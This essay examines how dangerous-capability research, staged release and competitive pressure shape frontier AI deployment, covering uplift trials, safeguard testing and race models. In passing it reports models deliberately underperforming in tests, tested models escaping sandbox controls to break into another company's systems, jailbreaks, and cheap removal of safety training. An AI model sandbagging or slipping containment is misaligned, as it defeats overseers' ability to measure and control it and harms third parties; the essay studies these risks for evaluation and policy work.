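# How research on dangerous AI capabilities and staged release affect the pressure to deploy frontier models

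## What dangerous capabilities, release and deployment pressure mean

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. A single model can write prose, answer questions about medicine or law, and write and run computer code. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the companies that build them. Before a new model reaches customers, its developer usually tests it for abilities that could enable severe harm, then decides who may use it, on what terms and how soon. People disagree about whether the testing itself pushes models toward release or whether the push comes mostly from competition and money, and the answer depends a good deal on what "release" and "pressure" mean.

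A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable severe harm if someone misuses it or if the model acts outside human control. Twelve companies had published rules for handling such abilities by December 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists help with biological weapons, cyberattack, and the automation of AI research as the hazards that recur most often in these rules. Whether a capability is dangerous depends on uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with the other resources available to them. A model that repeats information found in any library adds little uplift, even if its output looks alarming. OpenAI's rules put the "High" threshold in biology at the point where a model gives novices meaningful help toward creating a known threat, compared with unlimited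 access to the tools of 2021.

Dangerous-capability research measures, draws out or deliberately produces these abilities to understand them. It relies on elicitation, which means prompting a model, giving it tools or training it further to bring out the most it can do, because a model's first answers often fall short of what a patient and skilled user could get from it.

### Why one ability can be both hazardous and valuable

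Software flaws are the clearest example. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program's code that an outsider can take advantage of, for instance by making the program write to a part of memory it shouldn't. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* separates discovery (noticing the mistake) from exploit development (building a working attack from it). Defenders need discovery to write a patch, while attackers need both discovery and an exploit. A security team can also use an exploit to show that a flaw is serious.

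Developers cannot easily remove a model's dangerous capabilities while keeping its useful ones. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking skill. The company's researchers wrote that they had not explicitly trained the model to have that skill. It came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at both patching vulnerabilities and exploiting them. A developer that trained away the hacking skill would probably lose some of the coding skill that programmers pay for.

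Britain has seen AI used for both cyber defence and attack. *When AI leaves the lab* describes weekly hackathons in which officials scanned government code with frontier models. A pilot called Project DROMOS found hundreds of potential flaws, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, the trade body's summary of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) yearly report. NCSC head Richard Horne warned that attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at a scale "that was once unimaginable", as quoted in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. Since September 2026, the NCSC has recorded break-ins by people using autonomous penetration-testing tools, which defenders also use to find holes in their own networks, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*.

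Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends partly on time. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, while a defender has to confirm the finding, tell the software's maintainers, write a fix and get people to install it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) identifies these steps, rather than finding flaws, as the bottleneck. So the order in which people get such a model can matter as much as whether they get it.

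### The range of release

A company has many options between keeping a model secret and letting anyone copy it. Solaiman (2023) describes six levels in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, and Bengio and colleagues use seven. Five steps cover most decisions about frontier models. They run from internal deployment, where a model is used inside the company that built it, to open weights, where anyone can download the numerical parameters that make the model work.

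| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer can monitor | What the developer can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Its own staff and systems | Whatever it chooses to log | The model, at any time |
| Vetted partners | Organisations it has picked and checked | Requests from known organisations | One partner's access, or the whole programme |
| Paid interface | Approved customers, whose software sends requests to its servers | Requests and paying accounts | Accounts, features, model versions |
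| General availability | Anyone who signs up | Requests, with weak evidence of who sent them | The same things, but with every customer affected |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Almost nothing | Only its own hosted copy |

The ladder is a simplification, because "paid interface" describes how a model reaches people and "general availability" describes which people it reaches. A model can therefore have a paid interface without being generally available. For example, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that partners in its vetted programme for Claude Mythos Preview would pay by usage after an initial period of free credits, through its own interface or those of three large cloud providers.

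Internal deployment gives the developer the most control over a model and outsiders the least information about it. A common definition covers only systems available "exclusively for the developing organization". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects that limit because it would leave out models that staff use for safety-critical work while customers use them too. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that the exclusive period may be temporary or permanent, and lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that their makers appear to have used internally before release. In most of the cases that *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examined, "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release, so a company can hold back a release and still deploy the model. The developer's control is also incomplete, since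 someone could steal the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

A developer that releases a model only to vetted partners knows who is using it. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also preparing to offer a similar model to a small set of companies. But an approved user can share a screen or a password, as Solaiman notes, and a leak of the weights cannot be undone. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service but withheld the weights, which leaked 12 days later.

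A paid interface, usually called an API (application programming interface), sends every request through machines that the developer or its cloud partners run. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what this lets a host do: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and retire the model. Safeguards here are measures that limit misuse, such as training the model to refuse risky requests or adding a classifier, a separate AI system that detects risky requests or answers and blocks or reroutes them. A host cannot take back an answer it has already sent. If a customer obtains a working exploit and the company then closes the account, the exploit still works until somebody patches the flaw.

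These measures remain available after general release, but using them becomes more disruptive. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a jailbreak, a way past the safeguards. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that Anthropic would disable both models for every customer in order to comply. Amazon's cloud division, which resold the models, confirmed that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in all regions, according to The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic's Fable 5. Here's why*. After the government lifted the controls, Anthropic brought the models back with a new classifier, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*.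 A company can evidently take a hosted model away from millions of people at short notice and return it in altered form, but it will be reluctant to do so. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a commercial product in such wide use.

Developers cannot recall a model once they have released its weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly" from the moment of release. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops casual users, but Bengio and colleagues expect that motivated people will still find one. Anyone with a copy can also remove the safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of computing. The developer's pre-release tests are then a poor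 guide to the versions in circulation. Licences are a weak substitute for control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's models despite terms that forbade it. Open weights also have real benefits. Researchers can examine the model closely, developers can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines.

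### Staged release, tiered access and pre-deployment review

Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, and its testers find that the model can break into poorly defended networks unaided. In February, in a pre-deployment review, a release board reads the results and a report from outside evaluators. The board can delay, change or stop the launch, and it rules out general sale until a classifier reliably catches hacking requests. The company then uses staged release, which means widening access over time. It opens the model to 50 firms that maintain widely used software in March, to 200 in June, and to everyone in October, once the classifier has passed its tests. The company also uses tiered access, which means giving users different levels of access at the same time. In November, a shopkeeper and a hospital's security team both ask for a working attack on an old mail server.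 The classifier blocks the shopkeeper's request, but the security team gets an answer because the company has verified its identity and job.

Staged release, access tiers and approval to deploy can each exist without the others. OpenAI staged GPT-2 in 2019 by publishing four successively larger versions over nine months, with no need for tiers. A company can keep tiers permanently, with no intention of widening them. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), for example, which proposes ways to favour cyber defenders, includes a "deny by default" option that admits only a select few. A board can also approve an immediate release to the whole world.

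Writers use "staged release" more loosely than its definitions suggest. Solaiman uses it for releasing a system in steps over a predetermined time, which includes releasing increasingly strong versions, as with GPT-2. Bengio and colleagues use it for releasing the same model to progressively larger groups. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) uses it for a period of partial access before a developer publishes the weights, a final stage that cannot be reversed.

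An observer can detect stages by comparing what one user can do on two dates, and tiers by comparing what two users can do on the same date. Review is harder to detect because, from outside, a board that always approves looks the same as no board. A real board has the authority to refuse and some record of having used it. That authority is common on paper. Of the twelve frontier safety frameworks (companies' published rules) that METR compared, nine set conditions for halting deployment.

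### Deployment pressure

Deployment pressure is anything that makes releasing a model sooner or more widely the easier choice for the people who decide. It includes a rival's launch date and the money a company has already spent on training, but also reasons that most people would respect, such as defenders being safer with a model than without it. Anthropic gave that reason for hurrying in June 2026, along with a forecast that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Being under pressure doesn't make a company reckless, since it may still hold back, and a company under very little pressure may release a model because it expects the release to do good.

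Competition is the most familiar source of pressure to deploy. Bengio and colleagues observe that a firm that delays a release for extra testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in which 272 experts scored risks and could revise their scores after reading one another's comments, predicts that market forces will push firms to release models even when they know internally that outsized harm is probable. Both are expectations about incentives, which are weaker evidence than decisions that those incentives demonstrably changed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) grants that competition can affect evaluation, access, safety margins and timing, but adds that liability and coordination can alter the outcome. It asks anyone who claims an effect of competition to establish it in the setting at issue. Evidence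 of such an effect could include a test period that managers cut short, a rule they rewrote just before a launch, or a date they moved to match a competitor's.

### Two claims that need separate evidence

People often confuse two claims about where the pressure to deploy comes from. One is that studying dangerous capabilities speeds release, because researchers who draw out a capability also learn how to turn it into a product, or because their completed tests remove an obstacle to launch. The other is that partial release makes full release more likely, because it is harder to refuse everyone else once some customers depend on a model and no disaster has followed.

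Claude Mythos Preview shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of research from those of partial release. Anthropic's researchers found the hacking ability, the company gave access to about 50 organisations, and two months later it added roughly 150 more. The finding itself slowed release, even though the sequence looks like research leading to release. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the model's skill at building exploits as a primary motivation for choosing the restricted programme over a general release. Only the later expansion is evidence about the effect of partial release, and its cause is uncertain. Anthropic had said on the programme's first day that its eventual goal was to let users deploy models of this class at scale, so partial access did not create that goal, though it may have hastened it. A more cynical reading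 comes from *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, which remarks that a firm whose model leads the field has little to lose by creating a buzz while it prepares for commercial use. If internal plans bore that out, the alarming finding would have served as advertising, which would give some support to the claim that research adds to the pressure to deploy.

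Whether studying hazards speeds release depends on what the company would have done without the research. A company that skips the tests has no findings to delay its launch. Evidence that the research speeds release would include a commercial feature that grew out of elicitation work, a launch that managers approved earlier because the tests were complete, or a competitor that sped up after reading a published result. Launches that findings delayed, narrowed or stopped would be evidence against it. A simple correlation between heavy study and quick release is of little use, because a model's capability could lead to both. Developers have most reason to study their most capable models, and customers want those models most.

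Testing whether partial release makes full release more likely requires a different comparison, between models released to selected partners and equally capable models kept inside the company. The comparison would cover which models were later released to everyone, how soon, and on what conditions. The conditions are probably the most informative. If a company names the safeguards it needs before widening access and waits for them, full release simply follows its plan. If it widens access before the safeguards exist, and managers cite demand from partners, the claim that partial release leads to full release looks much stronger. Partial releases that stay partial for years, or shrink, are evidence against that claim.

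Dates alone seldom show why a company released a model when it did. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic wrote that opening Mythos-level capabilities to everyone would require safeguards that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built. By 12 June Fable 5, which The Indian Express describes as having Mythos-level capabilities, was on sale with safeguards that blocked sensitive uses such as cybersecurity. Either the safeguards had been close to ready or the company had changed its standard, and an outsider would need the test results and the standard the company applied to tell which.

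The public record is also lopsided, because it shows launches but often omits decisions not to launch. Policymakers and the public have little view of internal deployments, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, so a model that a company tested, judged too hazardous to sell and kept for its own engineers may never appear in that record. Counting only published launches therefore misses the strongest evidence against the claim that studying hazards speeds release.

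## How dangerous capabilities are studied, and the risks of studying them

Researchers who study a dangerous capability usually begin by choosing a threat scenario: who the attacker is, what harm the attacker wants to cause and what currently stands in the way. This choice limits what they can conclude from the results, because the same model may be useless to one attacker and valuable to another. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's resources to a ladder with some rungs already in place. A model's explanation of uranium enrichment gives an ordinary person no centrifuges or uranium, but it could be worth much more to a state that already has nuclear scientists and a civilian nuclear industry.

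Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, show how specific a scenario can be. They tested a pre-release model for Amazon on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN). For the first three, the scenario assumed a lone extremist with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. For nuclear weapons, it assumed a black-market smuggler with $75,000. Volunteers played these attackers. Those in the biology test had to have taken at least one college course in the subject but not completed a degree in it, so the study did not measure how much the model would help a trained biologist.

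### Automated tests, red-teaming and elicitation

The tests that need the fewest resources are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that software can score. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, of its members' methods, describes using benchmarks to help decide whether a new model needs deeper study. It probably doesn't if it consistently scores lower on biology than an older model that the developer judged safe to release.

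That shortcut fails for frontier models, which have no safer predecessor of equal ability. Benchmarks used to be reassuring because models scored below human experts. In a post for METR (2026), a researcher recalled that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Scores like that can no longer rule out danger, but they don't prove it either, because benchmarks don't test whether a person could put the answers to use.

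Developers also use red-teaming, in which specialists pose as attackers and try to get hazardous help from the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists it as one of three main methods, with automated tests and human uplift trials. Red-teamers can prove that a model can produce something dangerous. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that red-teaming usually stops as soon as harmful text appears, and that reports rarely compare the result with what the same person could have done with a web search.

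All of these tests depend on elicitation, or how well testers draw out a model's capabilities. A model that refuses a question about toxins gets a low score even if it could have answered correctly, so some developers keep a "low-refusal" version for testing. The Frontier Model Forum advises matching the elicitation effort to what a realistic attacker could manage.

Testers can still miss capabilities that a model already has. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, give the example of GPT-3, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could greatly improve its performance. A model may also deliberately underperform during a test. A capability result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a margin in case better techniques reveal more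 capability, and treating results as valid for a limited time.

A lower bound on a model's capability isn't a lower bound on harm, because someone who gets a correct protocol from the model may still ruin the experiment. Trials with human participants can measure how often that happens.

### One uplift trial and its limits

An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who don't. Vaccaro and colleagues express the result as a ratio:

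U = performance with the model ÷ performance without it

A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and 5 means a fivefold improvement. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, and they treat that as a warning that the model has given people an ability they lacked altogether. They also recommend testing the model alone to see whether the people contribute anything.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked through 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The organisers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone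 attempted five tasks that together model the construction of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which participants had used a model.

Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

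There were modest signs that AI helped elsewhere. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the estimate was also compatible with no effect. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

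Hong and colleagues planned their trial for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its finding of no significant difference doesn't show that the models gave no uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues want such trials to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a concern, and want researchers who claim safety to show that the effect falls within a limit set beforehand.

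The trial could overstate or understate the risk from a real attacker. The organisers supplied a working laboratory and its materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, so a determined attacker might get more from the same models. The trial also covered only novices, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

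*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one of the five tasks, joining pieces of DNA. Of 60 people who requested materials, 27 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. The original analysis had suggested that nearly everyone in the model group who requested materials had chosen the right pieces, which pointed to poor hands-on skill as the obstacle. The researchers also found that mid-2025 models had made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. They expect newer models to give more uplift, but only a new trial can measure how much more.

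Written and computer-based tests have found larger effects than the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology questions from about 5% to over 17%. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Neither result contradicts the laboratory trial, because writing a protocol is a smaller step than carrying it out.

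The evidence on how much uplift raises the risk of disaster is opinion. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasters who thought that a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A company can't easily gather better evidence for every launch. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it ran. The METR post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that developers run on each model in between.

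### Testing with safeguards off and on

Testing a model with its safeguards off shows what someone could do with it after getting past them, by jailbreaking the model or stealing its weights, while testing with safeguards on shows how readily the version customers use will help with a dangerous request. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should publish both results, because the right decision depends on the two together.

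| Safeguards off | Safeguards on | What Bowen and colleagues infer |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Model refuses | Probably safe to sell, and even to release as open weights |
| No dangerous capability found | Model complies | Possibly safe now, but refusals need work before a stronger model arrives |
| Dangerous capability found | Model refuses | Possibly safe as a hosted service, with the weights well guarded |
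| Dangerous capability found | Model complies | No deployment of any kind until safeguards improve |

They illustrated the point by testing four models then in wide use on chemistry questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 were about equally knowledgeable, answering 70–75% correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, while o1 complied with 10–15%. A regulator who saw only the knowledge scores would have treated these two models alike, and one who saw only the refusals would have grouped o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which refused about as often but knew much less. The test used only 39 dangerous requests. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated underlying knowledge from multiple-choice questions that the models would answer anyway.

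Tests give only a lower bound on what a model can be made to do, whether its safeguards are on or off. With safeguards off, testers may not draw out everything the model can do. With safeguards on, they can try only the jailbreaks they know about, and people keep inventing new ones. Bowen and colleagues accept this and advise decision-makers to leave a safety margin.

A survey of company reports found few that covered tests both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had reported both for o1. Anthropic had concentrated on a low-refusal version, and Google had published dangerous-capability results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on. Outside evaluators mostly had access to the safeguarded versions.

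If a model lacks a dangerous ability, a company can reasonably argue that this one good result is enough for the current launch, because the model's refusals hardly matter. Bowen and colleagues reply that the developer will need working refusals for the next model, and that an early test shows whether it has them. They respond less convincingly to the worry that producing a version without safeguards creates something worth stealing. They recommend strong security and restricted access, which reduce the danger, but the version still exists.

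### Comparing results with a threshold

An uplift measurement affects a release only if someone has decided how much uplift is too much. Gupta and colleagues set their limits before collecting data. Some of their 527 participants wrote attack plans with public internet tools, others with the model, and a third group planned without the model and then revised their plans with it. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring range, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones.

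Only the radiological plans met that standard, although the specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in slightly more of the chemical cases (69%) than the radiological ones. The quality of the model's answers was therefore a poor guide to whether it improved on what people could already do. Before wider deployment, Amazon trained the model to address the problems found and updated its content filter. The model was below the thresholds when the test was repeated.

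This is a fairly clear example of a test changing a product, but the thresholds are open to argument. Gupta and colleagues applied a strict statistical correction for multiple comparisons and required an improvement in both kinds of plan. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections can hide real risks, and that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. The choice may have mattered for chemical weapons, where revising plans with the model produced an operational improvement that came close to the threshold. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are specialists' guesses about what would have worked.

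### How the research can itself do harm

Shevlane and colleagues, who included staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, supported testing for dangerous capabilities. But they listed several ways the tests could make matters worse, besides affecting rival developers and tempting people to trust a reassuring result too much.

Publishing a result can draw attention to a capability. By one account, the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. A government that learns that a model can find serious flaws in software may start its own programme, even if the report contains no technical detail. This danger is greatest when few people know about the capability. Once millions of customers can try the model, a report reveals much less.

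The materials behind a result are easier to reuse than the result itself. Someone could train another model on a dataset of hazardous questions and answers to improve the skill the dataset was meant to measure. Elicitation techniques can also be reused, since a prompt that took specialists weeks to develop may work on similar models, including open-weight ones. Published datasets can also end up in training data and allow later models to pass a test without becoming any safer. Shevlane and colleagues suggest keeping some tests private.

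But secrecy makes the results harder to check, because outsiders can't judge whether a developer tried hard enough if they don't know what it tried. Bowen and colleagues propose that companies publish whether a model crossed a threshold and give the full methods to government institutes in confidence. That would keep the methods from the public and still let someone outside the company examine the work.

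Some researchers go further and train a model to be dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish between applying off-the-shelf methods to an existing model and developing a dangerous capability through new research. Anyone with moderate skill could repeat the off-the-shelf work, so doing it adds little to existing risk. New methods can add more, and if the resulting model is also highly capable, Shevlane and colleagues say the work may need very high security and a demanding risk assessment beforehand.

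Tests can also cause harm while they are running. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing hacking tests with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Shevlane and colleagues had warned in 2023 that a badly managed test of whether a model could spread by itself might let it do so. Testers need realistic conditions to learn much, but these are harder to seal off.

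### The comparison with gain-of-function research

Critics of research on dangerous AI capabilities sometimes compare it with gain-of-function research in virology, in which scientists alter pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* traces the dispute over that research to two 2012 papers by teams that had modified H5N1 bird flu, which kills around half of the people known to have caught it. Both teams showed that their modified virus could pass between ferrets through the air. The scientists said the findings would help the world prepare for a pandemic. Opponents feared an accident, or that someone would use the papers as a blueprint. A US advisory board first recommended leaving out the exact mutations, then reversed itself and supported publication with some revisions.

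The comparison fits best for models deliberately trained to be dangerous. In both fields, researchers create a hazard on purpose to study it, then must contain it and decide how much to publish. They face much the same question about publishing reusable elicitation techniques as about publishing the list of mutations.

The term "gain-of-function" fits ordinary capability testing badly. The ferret experiments gave a virus an ability it wasn't known to have, whereas a developer testing a finished model is usually looking for abilities that commercial training has already produced, such as Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill. One commenter on the forum question *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* notes that the biological term covers a few specific functions, such as how readily a pathogen spreads. Another objects that all technological development is gain-of-function research on matter,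 and that the danger of the gained function is what matters. If the label covers every improvement to a model, it doesn't distinguish the work of testers from that of product teams.

Another argument for studying dangerous capabilities is that others will build them anyway. If several companies are months from having a similar model, one company's decision not to examine its own does little to keep the capability out of the world. The argument is strong for skills that customers will pay for, such as coding and finding software flaws. It is much weaker for a model trained specifically to help design pathogens, since few commercial developers would have a reason to build one. Even when rivals are sure to catch up, a delay of several months can give people valuable time to fix vulnerable software.

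The remaining defence of this research is that its benefits can outweigh its risks. A company that doesn't check its models for dangerous abilities may sell them without knowing. Amazon's test required people to write attack plans, which are risky to keep, but it exposed a radiological problem in time for the company to reduce it. Many experiments carry far less risk. For example, researchers can learn how a weak model cheats a weak supervisor without giving anyone a dangerous tool. These cases support measuring what a model can do and studying misbehaviour on a small scale. Training a powerful model to be as harmful as possible needs a separate justification, based on what might escape and what researchers could learn by safer means.

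Who makes that estimate also matters. Scientists can become attached to their projects, and those least worried about a risk are the most likely to take up the work, so they will tend to underestimate it. The New Atlantis partly blames this kind of self-government for the virologists' eventual loss of influence. Experts argued for years in journals and government committees, treating the question as a technical one for specialists, until Covid made it a public one and politicians took over. Hong and colleagues took a modest precaution against relying on their own judgement by having a board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assess the ethical risks of publishing their trial. But the board also included representatives of two of the trial's funders, one of them the Frontier Model Forum.

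## The argument that studying dangerous capabilities speeds deployment

Some critics argue that dangerous-capability research not only risks accidents and leaks but also hastens the release of models, even when researchers carry it out safely. This could happen in four ways. A company or government may learn from tests that a model can do something valuable. Rivals may learn from published results that they are behind. Managers may treat a passed test as permission to launch. And evaluators, who depend on developers for access to models, may come to defend an arrangement they were supposed to check.

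### Tests that reveal something worth selling

A test speeds a launch in this way only if testers find an ability the company would otherwise have missed, somebody wants to buy it, and managers release the model sooner or more widely as a result.

Demand for dangerous capabilities is plausible, at least for finding software flaws. Managers also have reasons to like an alarming result. In the essay *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht observes that a warning about a model's cyber risks also advertises its cyber skill. Developers can amplify such warnings by choosing which results to feature in the report that accompanies a new model. Safety research has also improved a product before. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers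 first developed it as a safety technique, and it also made chatbots more helpful.

This argument's weak premise is that the company would otherwise have missed the ability. Product teams and customers already look for any skill with a large market. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general gains in coding, so programmers using the model would probably have noticed it soon after launch. The abilities a company is most likely to overlook, such as help with making a nerve agent, have almost no lawful buyers. Governments are the main exception, because an army might want an offensive tool that ordinary customers would not ask for.

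Companies' published research gives this argument little support. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about human feedback, nine were about safety evaluations, and only one involved "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise badly behaved to study them. Delaney and colleagues didn't expect companies' incentive to work on model organisms to grow much. If deliberately making models dangerous led reliably to products, companies would presumably do more of it. However, the count covers only published papers, and companies have good reason to keep commercially useful findings private.

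Elicitation techniques could also end up in products, because a prompt or set of tools that helps testers may help customers. Paul Christiano, who helped set up the evaluation team that became METR, argued in 2023 that such discoveries seldom depend on testers. Several people independently discovered step-by-step prompting within two months of GPT-3's release, well before the published research on it. He said the method spread slowly because few people had access to GPT-3 and it didn't yet work very well.

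### Results that show rivals they are behind

A developer's report on its model's dangerous capabilities also shows how good the model is, because dangerous abilities tend to improve along with general ones. If the developer publishes the report before launch, rivals may discover that they are behind, cut their own safety work and rush out a competing model. The last step is doubtful, because a company that learns it is behind might instead slow down or give up. Researchers have built formal models of races between developers to work out when each response makes sense.

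*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

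Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is small, the teams differ little in skill, so skimping on safety can easily decide the race.

Teams choose their safety levels knowing that the others are doing the same. The solution depends on what they know. For two teams, and up to a maximum of 1:

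- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each chooses s = µ ÷ 2e.
- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x ÷ (1 + e).
- If everyone knows everything, the leader chooses s = Δ ÷ e, where Δ is its lead.

Putting two sets of numbers into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
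|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters a lot, maximum enmity (µ = 2, e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill matters little, moderate enmity (µ = 0.5, e = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows, but a company that tests its own models can't choose it. It can only choose between private and public knowledge, and publishing is worse in the first row and better in the second. Armstrong and colleagues explain why publishing can be worse when skill matters a lot. With private knowledge, the winner is very careless only if it has low capability, which means that every team was weak. With public knowledge, a close match between the top two teams is enough to make the winner very careless, and this happens more often.

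Their model leaves no room for luck: the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed that assumption for two states racing to build a military technology. They gave each side a chance of winning that depends on the gap between their scores and on a number, m, that they call decisiveness:

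chance that side 1 wins = e^(m × score 1) ÷ (e^(m × score 1) + e^(m × score 2))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity. When m is near zero, the race is close to a coin toss. When m is very large, even the slightest advantage wins the race, as in the earlier model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge leads states to compete less if it reveals a wide gap between them, but to cut safety to get ahead if it reveals that they are close. In the case they plotted, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when m is above about 6 and safer when m is below that. They also found that races become more dangerous when the loser's carelessness can cause harm too. This describes AI better, since a company in second place still releases its models.

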